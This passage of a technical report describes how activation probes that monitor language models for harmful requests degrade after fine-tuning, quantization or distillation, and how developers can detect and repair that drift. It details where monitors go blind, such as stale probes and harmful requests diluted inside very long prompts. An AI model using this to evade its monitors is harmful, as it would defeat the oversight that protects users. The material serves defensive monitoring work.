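Fine-tuning a model changes the features that any probe on its activations receives, so S, G and P no longer describe those features. An auditor could reproduce the head perfectly from the old record, and the head could still be inaccurate on the new model. Researchers call this change in features "representation drift" and call a probe "stale" when drift has made it inaccurate.

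Reward heads mostly avoid this problem because the reward model's network stays the same when the policy changes (R2M is an exception). The evidence below therefore comes from probes.

### Carrying the totals across a linear change

In one simple case, the developer can update the totals without the old data. Suppose the new features are a fixed linear map of the old ones, φ′(x) = Aφ(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input. Substituting this into the sums gives

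S′ = ASAᵀ and G′ = AG

The new ridge head is w′ = (ASAᵀ + γI)⁻¹AG. Multiplying it by the new features and simplifying gives its score for x:

w′·φ′(x) = Gᵀ(S + γ(AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹φ(x)

The old head's score was Gᵀ(S + γI)⁻¹φ(x). The old and new scores agree for every dataset only if AᵀA = I, meaning A is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Any other map stretches or shrinks some directions. A stretched feature needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so the penalty on large weights reduces its contribution less.

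The toy probe with labels A and B illustrates this. In the table, a quarter turn sends features (a, b) to (−b, a).

| Change to the features | Head | Attack's score | Authorised test's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Quarter turn, old head kept | (0.4, −0.2) | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| Quarter turn, totals carried over | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Second feature doubled, totals carried over | (0.45, −0.18) | 0.45 | 0.09 |
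| Second feature doubled, totals and penalty carried over | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The last row replaces the penalty γI with γAAᵀ. This restores the old scores for any invertible A, because S + γI then transforms in the same way as S. The method also covers a constant shift in the features, because the feature that always equals 1 lets a larger linear map include the shift.

Real updates are not exactly linear. Let r(x) = φ′(x) − Aφ(x) be the part of the change that the best linear map A misses. The correct total is then G′ = AG + Σ r(x)y. The developer can estimate S′ by running unlabelled conversations through the new network, but G′ requires labelled ones because the last sum multiplies each example's remainder by its label. To get exact totals, the developer has to run every labelled conversation through the new network and recompute both S′ and G′.

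For 100,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each and a model with 8 billion parameters, this takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a few hours on one modern GPU. Having kept the text is the harder requirement, because a developer who discarded old examples, or kept only their features, can't rebuild the totals.

### How often probes go stale

Duan ran the broadest test, whose overall results appeared at the start. It covered two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four monitoring tasks: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and whether a model should refuse a prompt. For each model and task, Duan trained logistic probes at six layers, using five subsamples of the training data, and tested them under up to twelve kinds of update. Some compressed versions of Gemma weren't publicly available, so the test covered 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations.

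Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. The other seven used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small additional matrices. A developer can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the weights. QLoRA trains them on top of a quantized model.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more (%) | AUC ended below 0.70 (%) |
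|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, 8-bit or 4-bit loading | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8 | 0 |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3 | 13.8 |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2 | 13.8 |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8 | 13.8 |

With cutoffs from 0.03 to 0.07, quantization stayed below 7% and every kind of fine-tuning stayed above 35%, so the choice of cutoff doesn't explain the gap between them. The exact percentages for fine-tuning are less certain than 1,680 combinations would suggest, because they come from only eight trained adapters. Merging an adapter barely changed the results, so the merged rows largely repeat the unmerged ones.

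The tasks also differed greatly. These figures cover all the updates, including quantization.

| Monitoring task | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more (%) | Median change in detection at 5% false alarms (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1 | −13.8 |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9 | −8.7 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0 | −6.9 |
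| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9 | −1.7 |

The last column is closest to how a deployed monitor works. AUC for harmful requests fell by only 0.024, but at a 5% false-alarm rate the median probe missed nearly 9 more of every 100 harmful requests.

Fine-tuning a model on a behaviour didn't necessarily break the probe for that behaviour. Safety training changed how the models refused, but the refusal probes were the most stable of the four. The personal-information probes did worst, and some of the adapters had been trained to remove personal information from text. Duan also suggests that a narrow feature like the presence of a phone number may be easier to displace than a broad one like harmfulness.

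All these probes read the end of the prompt. In a smaller check with 12 combinations, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. A monitor that scores a conversation token by token may therefore degrade more than the main results suggest.

Duan also tried to forecast which probes would go stale, using only information available before anyone evaluates the updated model. The inputs included the task, the layer, the type of update, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations. When the forecaster ranked probes under a type of update it had never seen, its ranking correlated at 0.72 with the true one, where 1 would be perfect. The best simple table of past averages reached 0.58. For a model it had never seen, the forecaster barely beat the table (0.67 against 0.64), though the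 two models in the study provided little training data for this. A developer with hundreds of probes could use such forecasts to decide which ones to check first, although it is simpler to test them all if there are only a handful.

### Repairing a probe without labels

Stale probes often fail even though the new model still represents the concept, because the concept's direction has changed. Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cases, and the new probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC.

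A developer can reuse the old head on the new model without new labels by running the same unlabelled prompts through both models. Each prompt gives a pair of feature vectors, φ(x) from the old model and φ′(x) from the new one. The developer fits a matrix B that maps the new features back to the old ones, so that Bφ′(x) is close to φ(x), and then applies the old head to Bφ′(x).

Duan tested this on 216 combinations. In 105 of them the probe was accurate enough without repair, and the realignment repaired all of the other 111. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUC or ended above 0.70, but the best realigned probes performed about as well as before the update. Their AUC was 0.853 to 0.861 for personal information, compared with 0.855 before the update, and 0.954 to 0.958 for harmful requests, compared with 0.951. Maps fitted to shuffled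 pairs made the probes worse, so the correct pairing was essential.

For a linear head, the realignment simplifies to something familiar. The score w·Bφ′(x) equals (Bᵀw)·φ′(x), so the developer can replace the old weights with Bᵀw, and the deployed probe needs no extra computation. If the developer fits B by ridge regression, the new weights are

Bᵀw = (Σ φ′(x)φ′(x)ᵀ + γI)⁻¹ Σ φ′(x)s(x)

where s(x) = w·φ(x) is the old head's score. This is the ordinary ridge formula with the old scores in place of labels. Realigning a single linear head therefore amounts to training a new head to imitate the old one, and the developer never has to compute B.

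Realignment copies the old head's mistakes into the new head, including any that came from a bad batch of labels. To remove that batch, the developer can subtract it from the old totals, solve for the corrected old head and realign again. This removes the batch exactly from the old head, but the realigned head only imitates the corrected one and won't match a head fitted to the remaining labels on the new features.

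The unlabelled prompts also have to cover the cases that matter. If none of them resembles a request to sabotage a water plant, they provide little evidence about how the new model represents one. A developer should include the text of known attacks, which means keeping that text but not labelling it again.

### Probes that survive a large change

Other work has found much less damage. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was a chat model from the same developer, and the other was a reasoning model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1. Both successors required far more training than a small adapter does.

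The probes separated safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, a 450-prompt set whose safe prompts were written to include alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). On the successor models, the probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second, held-out set of prompts.

For each model, Tsatsos computed the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. In the successors, this direction had turned by 17° to 35°, so the features had clearly moved. The size of the turn didn't predict the change in AUC. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts.

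A simple model explains why a rotation of this size does limited damage. If the two classes form equally round clouds and the only change is a rotation by an angle θ, an unchanged probe keeps cos θ of the separation between them. For the reasoning models, that would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. One likely reason is that a head's score changes only when features move along its weight vector, so they can rotate a long way in other directions without affecting it.

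In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers repeatedly refitted probes while fine-tuning models, and the probes' directions moved by up to about 90°. New probes trained on the final models were nearly as accurate as new probes trained on the original models. The angle between an old and a new probe is therefore a poor measure of whether the model still encodes a concept.

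A probe can also raise more false alarms while its AUC stays the same, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks inputs. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but more inputs can cross a fixed alarm threshold. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. A developer who checked only the AUC would have missed this increase before releasing the monitor.

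### Probes that fail within 1,500 steps

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), by contrast, probes fitted to an earlier version of a model fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, in all three runs. A map fitted to about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored them. The same kind of map also worked between models trained from different random starting points, so the repair succeeded in all nine cases.

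Dingeto then restricted the map to see what kind of change had occurred. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, and nearly full recovery also required stretching or mixing 16 to 64 directions. When S and G are carried over with the usual penalty, a ridge head keeps its scores only if the change is a rotation. If Dingeto's result holds for larger models, a developer who carries over S and G should therefore transform the penalty too.

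The same paper describes a case that no map could repair. Dingeto trained a language model with 160 million parameters, using an extra objective that let linear probes read which of 64 common words had appeared in the recent text. He then continued training without that objective. The average AUC of freshly trained probes fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps and to 0.80 after 2,000, close to the level of a model never trained with the objective. Because the probes were fresh, the loss was in the features themselves. A developer can only distinguish this loss from ordinary drift by training a new probe on labelled data.

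### Probes designed to move between models

Another approach is to run the probe on features that change less when the model changes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes an input by its angles to a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors. With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. The main version joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, which avoids having to match layers between models.

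If a new model's activations were a rotated copy of the old model's, the angles between activations would stay the same. Independently trained models aren't exact rotations of each other, but their angles were similar enough for probes to transfer. The researchers trained a probe on one model and used it on another without new labels, choosing the source model by how well its probe worked on other models. The table shows how much of the AUC above 0.5 the transferred probe kept, compared with the same kind of probe trained on the target model.

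| Task | Share of above-chance AUC kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Which answer the model will choose in a quiz | 99.1 |
| Which quiz answer is correct | 90.7 |
| Whether the model's response is unsafe | 85.0 |
| Whether a mathematical solution will be correct | 88.1 |

Ordinary probes can't transfer from one model to another. Although Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and features, a quiz probe trained on one performed at chance on the other.

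Some transfers failed completely, which these averages don't show. On the mathematics task, transferred probes had an AUC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. On one set of quiz questions, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B performed close to chance. In both cases the target model contained the information, but the transferred probes couldn't extract it and their outputs gave no sign of the failure. Safety monitoring had the largest average loss of the four tasks, and the losses were even larger at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

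For a developer updating one model, testing probes after fine-tuning is more relevant. The researchers trained probes on XSTest and then fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests. On the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 8.1 points of AUC (one point is 0.01), while the angle-based probes lost 0.1 to 1.2. On the 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary probes lost 8.0 to 9.8 points and the angle-based probes lost 3.3 to 4.2.

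The angles may not be the main reason for this stability. With only one layer at a time, the angle-based probes on the larger model lost 6.5 to 13.0 points, more than the ordinary probes in every setting. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model should have helped if a shared rotation were the main problem, but it didn't reliably do so. Combining layers probably accounts for much of the stability. A fairer comparison would give an ordinary probe the same six layers as the angle-based probe.

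The method works with a ridge head, and S would have only 90,000 entries for 300 anchors. But each score takes more computation. With 32 layers of 4,096 features, comparing one input with 300 anchors takes about 39 million multiplications, compared with 4,096 for an ordinary probe. This is still less than 1% of the computation an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process a token. The angles between inputs and anchors also change somewhat when the model changes, so the old totals remain usable but become approximate.

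### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when we compare similar tasks. Tsatsos used XSTest, and so did Duan for his refusal probes. Those probes were the most stable of his four, with a median change in AUC of −0.005, well within the range that Tsatsos found. Duan's high overall rate comes mainly from tasks that Tsatsos didn't test.

The choice of task can't explain everything, because the Qwen probes in the study of relative representations were also trained on XSTest and lost 5 to 10 points. The studies also read the activations differently, which may explain part of the rest. Duan used the last token of a prompt in chat format, at six fixed layers. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text and chose the layer that worked best on the training prompts. Averaging reduces the effect of changes at any single token, and fine-tuning for chat may change a model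 most at the last token before a reply.

The difficulty of the original test may matter too. Tsatsos always tested probes on types of prompt not used to train them, and their AUC on the base models was 0.88 to 0.93. Duan's refusal probes started at 0.99. A probe that relies on details of its training prompts can lose more performance when the model changes, but Tsatsos's test would have lowered such a probe's score even before the update.

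Dingeto's drift experiments were apparently run on small synthetic models with 256 features that were still learning their basic task, whereas fine-tuning a finished model usually involves fewer and smaller steps. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* suggests that this difference could matter a lot. In small models, the number of steps needed to change behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the number needed to erode the underlying representations was inversely proportional to its square. When the learning rate was tripled, behaviour changed three times sooner and representations eroded about nine times sooner.

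That study measured whether a model still treated equivalent inputs alike. It didn't test whether old probes still worked, so it doesn't directly predict when a probe will stop working. Its results suggest that two fine-tuning runs with the same effect on behaviour can change the features quite differently. Pulling the weights towards their original values during fine-tuning slowed or prevented the loss of consistency across equivalent inputs, which gives a developer who controls the training a way to protect existing probes.

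Nobody appears to have evaluated the same probes across all these updates, so these explanations remain untested. A developer who knows only that a model was fine-tuned or distilled can't tell whether a probe will still work on it.

### What to do when the model changes

Before releasing a new version of the overseen model, the developer should run a fixed set of conversations through both versions and compare the old head's scores. This requires no labels, but the developer has to keep the old model until the comparison is done. If the scores have shifted but still rank the conversations in the same order, a new threshold may be enough. If the order has changed, the head needs repair. The developer should repeat the comparison after every fine-tuning run. After quantization, a smaller sample is usually enough, though small models may need more care. 4-bit quantization lowered the AUC of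 probes on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 3.6 points on average, compared with 0.2 on the 7-billion-parameter one.

The developer next realigns the head, using the old scores as targets. The developer should use many more conversations than there are features, and hold some back to check how closely the new scores match the old ones. Dingeto's 7,000 pairs were plenty for 256 features, but a head with 4,096 features would have fewer than two pairs per feature.

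A close match shows only that the new head imitates the old one, so the developer also needs to test it on labelled cases. Existing labels can usually be reused because they describe the text rather than the features. If the monitor judges the model's own responses, however, the developer should also label some of the new model's responses, since they will differ from the old model's. The test should measure detection at the deployed false-alarm rate, which takes more data than measuring AUC. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 1% to within about 0.2 points requires roughly 2,500 harmless conversations. Duan's test sets had at most about 150 harmless examples per task, so his results at 1% false alarms depend on one or two examples.

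If the developer has kept the labelled text, it is better to refit the head even when the realigned one passes. Refitting restores the link between the head and its labels, so the developer can again remove a bad batch exactly. The realigned head can protect the new model while the refit is under way. If only some of the text survives, the developer can refit with the penalty that pulls the weights towards a trusted head, here the realigned one, w₀:

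w = (S′ + γI)⁻¹(G′ + γw₀)

S′ and G′ come from the surviving examples. If a fully refitted head still performs badly, the new model may no longer encode the concept linearly at that layer.

Finally, the developer should close the old record and start a new one for the new model, with its own features, totals, threshold and release check. Old and new features must never go into the same totals. Subtracting an example's old features from the new S, for instance, would remove values that were never added and leave the example's actual contribution in place. The developer should label each head with the identifier of its model version. If they roll back the overseen model, they must also restore the old head, and if two versions serve users at the same time, each needs its own head and threshold.

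## When a linear head on frozen features is not accurate enough

A head can only reweight the features it receives, so some mistakes survive every update, whichever method computes it. Suppose the developer of the toy probe wants alarms for exploit code without authorisation, and for a (forged) authorisation without exploit code, but not for conversations with both features or neither. For any weights and any constant,

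s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = s(1, 1) + s(0, 0)

If both harmful scores are above the threshold, at least one of the harmless scores must be too. More labels don't help. With equal numbers of the four cases and a negligible penalty, least squares always gives every conversation a score of 0.5.

### Too few labels or too little information

In the toy example the features contain the answer, but no linear head can use it. A real probe may also fail because its features lack the information, or because the developer has too few labels or the wrong ones.

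| What the developer finds | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out cases keeps falling as labels are added | Too few labels | More labels |
| The error levels off, then falls when labels of the missed kind are added | Labels of the wrong kind | Labels for each kind of case |
| A small nonlinear probe on the same features does much better | Information that a linear head can't use | Nonlinear features |
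| Only a fine-tuned model, or a probe on other layers, does better | Information missing from this layer | Other layers, or a second classifier |

A single learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of labels, can mislead a developer. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. When the prompt for generating the conversations described only the concept, probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction reached an average AUC of 0.71. The same kind of probe reached 0.98 when trained on examples from the test distributions. This ceiling shows that the features did not cause the low score.

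The main difficulty was covering the different kinds of conversation. Within a single kind, probes got half of their eventual improvement from about 7 to 11 examples, whatever the concept. For high-stakes situations, training on one kind also improved the probe on the others. This happened much less for instruction-following, where a mixed training set needed about five times as many examples. The features were probably the bottleneck in a model with 1 billion parameters, from which probes could not learn instruction-following at all, even with the same data that worked on larger models.

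Errors that persist after refitting are another clue, but the training error alone says little. With fewer labels than features, a linear head can usually fit even random labels. A ridge head offers a better test at almost no extra cost. By the deletion formula, the error on an example after refitting without it is

(y − w·x) / (1 − xᵀPx)

In the toy probe with labels A and B, the error on A is 0.6 and xᵀPx is 0.4, so the error without A would be 1. This is correct because the head fitted to B alone gives every conversation a score of 0. If the data contains near-copies of an example, the developer should leave out the example and all its copies together. When two examples have almost the same features but opposite labels, someone should check the labels before concluding that the features are inadequate. An update to the overseen model usually moves the information rather than removing it,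 as Duan found by refitting probes.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests whether linearity is the problem by comparing a logistic probe with a small neural network of 128 hidden units at the same layer. A large gain from the network would mean that one linear direction doesn't capture the whole signal.

The broadest comparison is with a model fine-tuned on the same labels, although that model can do worse than the simpler one. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes needed fewer examples than a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, and about as many as one with 1 billion. Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, compared logistic regression on word and character counts with two fine-tuned language models, using up to 587 labelled emails from one inbox. With all the labels, the larger language model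 was 3.3 points more accurate at identifying message type, but 3.2 points less accurate on average at three yes-or-no questions. The test set had only 135 emails, so the 3.3-point difference is well within the margin of error.

The linear model never predicted either of the two rarest types, which had 7 and 8 training examples. The fine-tuned models found spam in some runs, but this is weak evidence because the test set had only two spam emails. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests, however, that a few positive examples may be enough for a rare class if negative ones are plentiful, although part of its evidence comes from spam detection, which is easy for a language model.

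### How much accuracy a cheap monitor gives up

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Anthropic, 2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues directly compared probes on a large model with separate classifiers that needed 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the large model's computation. They trained these detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. They scored each detector by the area under its detection curve for false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, weighting each tenfold range equally.

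The two best probes performed better than the 2% classifier but worse than the 9% classifier. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier. Retraining only the large model's final layer did slightly better than the 25% classifier, and retraining up to 16 layers did not clearly improve on that.

Retraining one layer is a compromise between refitting a linear head and fine-tuning the whole network. Everything below the layer stays frozen, so a release check only has to rerun that layer. But the layer combines information from many tokens, so the developer has to store features for every token, and because it is nonlinear, the developer can't use the ridge formula.

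In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap by giving the probe activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get harmful information. The probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful exchanges. It did better than their smaller classifier and nearly as well as the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. It stopped improving after training on about a quarter of the data.

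Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's gave fewer misses than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than the two classifiers' mistakes did. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. The table compares the complete systems. A serious failure is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

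| System | Computation (first system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused (%) | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

The saving in computation is clear, but the lower failure rate in the last row is uncertain. It is based on one failure in about 198,000 queries, which is consistent with a true rate between 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand.

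A closed-form version of this probe would be awkward to fit. With 46 layers of 4,096 features, S would need 284 GB in double precision, compared with 134 MB for one layer. The training loss also gives more weight to tokens that the probe scores highly, so the weighting changes whenever the head does. A developer could freeze the weighting at its current values and solve a weighted ridge problem, but the accuracy figures above are not for that version.

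The accuracy of the Gemini probes depends heavily on how they combine token scores. Kramár and colleagues tested them on cyber misuse, including prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. All figures below are percentages. "Harmless security chats" are conversations about security that resemble attacks, and the last column is a weighted error over nine test sets that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most.

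| Monitor | Long harmful prompts missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Harmful chats missed | Harmless security chats flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 6.18 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 | 2.38 |
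| Attention within short windows, highest window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 2.04 |

A harmful request of 1,000 tokens inside 900,000 tokens of code gets only about 0.1% of the weight in an average of token scores. The two linear probes had the same kind of training and differ in how they combine token scores in use, so the first probe's misses don't mean its features lacked the information. Taking the highest moving average fixes the misses but gives a long harmless prompt many chances to trigger a false alarm.

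Training on long prompts also solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost. The windowed probe did almost as well when trained only on short prompts. No monitor was best on every test, and the differences between the best few are uncertain.

The attention probes pass the activations through a small neural network and then take a learned weighted average over tokens. If the developer freezes both parts, the score is linear in the final weights and the ridge formula applies. The formula doesn't work for the windowed probe, because changing the final weights can change which window scores highest.

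### Adding nonlinear features

A fixed nonlinear expansion keeps the closed form. The developer replaces the features x with

z = max(0, Rx + c)

where R and c are random numbers chosen once, and fits the ridge head to z. The zero replaces every negative entry. In the toy example, the single extra feature max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 only when exploit code and authorisation appear together. A head with weights of 1, 1 and −2 then scores the harmful cases 1 and the harmless ones 0.

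R and c never change, so S, G and the formulas for forecasting and deletion work exactly as before. An expansion cannot recover information that the original features lack. The evidence that random expansions improve accuracy comes from image benchmarks in analytic continual learning, so a developer should first check whether a small nonlinear probe helps.

### Recursive updates inside a language model

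Knowledge editing takes closed-form updates deeper, into the layers that produce the features. RLSEdit, the method that Wang and colleagues kept stable over 10,000 edits, treats a linear map W inside the network as a least-squares problem. For edit i, the rows of Kᵢ are inputs to the map and the rows of Vᵢ are the outputs it should produce. After t edits, W minimises

Σ ‖KᵢW − Vᵢ‖² + λ²‖W − W₀‖² + μ²‖K₀W − V₀‖²

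The λ term keeps W near the original weights W₀. The μ term preserves the map's outputs V₀ for a chosen set of inputs K₀. If C is the inverse of the accumulated input products, penalties included, the update for a new batch is

W′ = W + C′Kᵀ(V − KW)

This is RLS for many outputs at once, with C in the role of P. Both kinds of preservation are approximate. The paper bounds how far the outputs for K₀ can move by adding up the error on each new batch, measured before that batch's update, and dividing the total by μ. The bound therefore loosens as edits accumulate.

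The experiments edited five layers of Llama-3-8B and five of Qwen2.5-7B, in batches of 100 facts. AlphaEdit, the main competing method, prevents changes to a protected set of outputs. The table gives success rates in per cent after all 10,000 edits.

| Model and method | Edited facts | Same facts, reworded | Similar facts that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RLSEdit | 89.9 | 72.8 | 60.6 |
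| Llama, AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 58.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 74.8 | 64.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen, RLSEdit | 94.5 | 68.6 | 73.4 |
| Qwen, AlphaEdit | 94.1 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 65.7 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

RLSEdit clearly beat fine-tuning, but on Qwen it was only level with AlphaEdit. On Llama, the first 500 edits had a success rate of 71.2% after all the edits had been made, well below the overall 89.9%, although the objective weights every edit equally. One likely reason is that later edits to the lower layers changed the inputs to the higher ones, so the Kᵢ recorded for early edits no longer described the network.

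Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, use recursion differently in a method called M-ORE, for models that take both images and text. M-ORE writes each weight change as BA, where A is a fixed random matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1, and only B changes. If G is now the gradient of the loss on the new edit with respect to B, the update is

B′ = B − ηGP

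The method then updates P with the Sherman-Morrison formula, using the average input features from that step. P shrinks later steps in directions that earlier edits used heavily, but the result is still a gradient step and doesn't solve a least-squares problem over all the edits. Each edited module has its own P, because image features are much larger than text features and would dominate a shared one.

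The main tests applied 1, 10 and 100 edits, one at a time. After 100 edits to LLaVA-v1.5, M-ORE had a success rate of 97.4% on questions about images and 94.6% on captions. LiveEdit, which stores a separate small module for each edit, reached 90.2% and 78.5%. M-ORE's average over all five measures was 1.8 points higher than LiveEdit's on image questions and 7.1 points higher on captions. On a second model, BLIP2-OPT, these leads were only 0.5 and 1.9 points.

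These figures are weak evidence of whether early edits last because, under the paper's definitions, each edit is scored immediately after it is made, and side effects are measured against the model from one step earlier. Letting A change lowered the average on captions from 90.7 to 72.6, but neither of the two main ablations removed P, so they don't isolate the effect of the recursion.

### Why an exact layer gives an inexact forecast

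Solving for one layer's weights determines that layer's outputs for given inputs, but the rest of the network is nonlinear, so its final output may not change in proportion. Suppose the edited layer computes wx, a later step outputs max(0, wx − 1), and the edit raises w from 0.5 to 1.5. For x = 1, wx rises by 1 and the output rises from 0 to 0.5. For x = 2, wx rises by twice as much, but the output rises from 0 to 2, which is four times as much.

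A language model has many such steps after the edited layer. Attention also spreads a change at one token to later tokens, and during generation, one different word can change all the text after it. In M-ORE's tests, some answers to unrelated questions changed, mostly where the model's top two answers had been close.

The developer therefore has to rerun stored conversations to get their new scores, as after fine-tuning. Deleting a bad batch also becomes approximate when several layers are edited, because the batch changes the inputs recorded for later edits. Subtracting the batch's contribution from each layer's totals does not remove that indirect effect.

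### Combining a formula-updated head with a larger classifier

A safer way to gain accuracy is to leave the head simple and add a stronger classifier behind it. In the production system from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned Haiku classifier. The final score for those is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During a month of testing on real traffic, about 5,500 of every 100,000 queries went to the classifier, and the system would have refused 50, or 0.05% of all queries.

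Other studies support the same arrangement. In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. Kramár and colleagues used the probe alone for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. All these probes were trained by gradient descent, so nobody has yet shown how well a head updated in closed form would perform in this role.

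The developer could update such a head daily and retrain the classifier every few months. Between retrainings, most of the release check stays exact. If an update changes the head's score by Δ, the final score of an exchange that the classifier already scores changes by 0.55Δ. The developer has to run the classifier only on stored exchanges that newly cross the threshold for being sent to it.

The developer should choose that threshold mainly by how many known harmful cases it misses, because the classifier can't catch a harmful exchange that never reaches it, while a false alarm at this stage only uses some computation. The developer can use the limit on how far one label can lower a stored attack's score to identify which attacks are at risk of no longer reaching the classifier.

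Rollback is exact only for the head. If a contractor's bad labels went into both the head and the classifier, the developer can subtract them from the head the same day, but they keep affecting the classifier until its next retraining. Keeping recent labels out of the classifier until someone has checked them would reduce this problem.

A developer can also use the formula to weight the two scores, by adding the classifier's score as an extra feature in a second ridge head for escalated exchanges. Retraining the classifier then changes only one row and one column of S and one entry of G, which the developer can recompute by running the new classifier on the labelled text. The developer should fit this head on labels that the classifier wasn't trained on, because a classifier looks more accurate on its training data than it is, and the formula would give its score too much weight.
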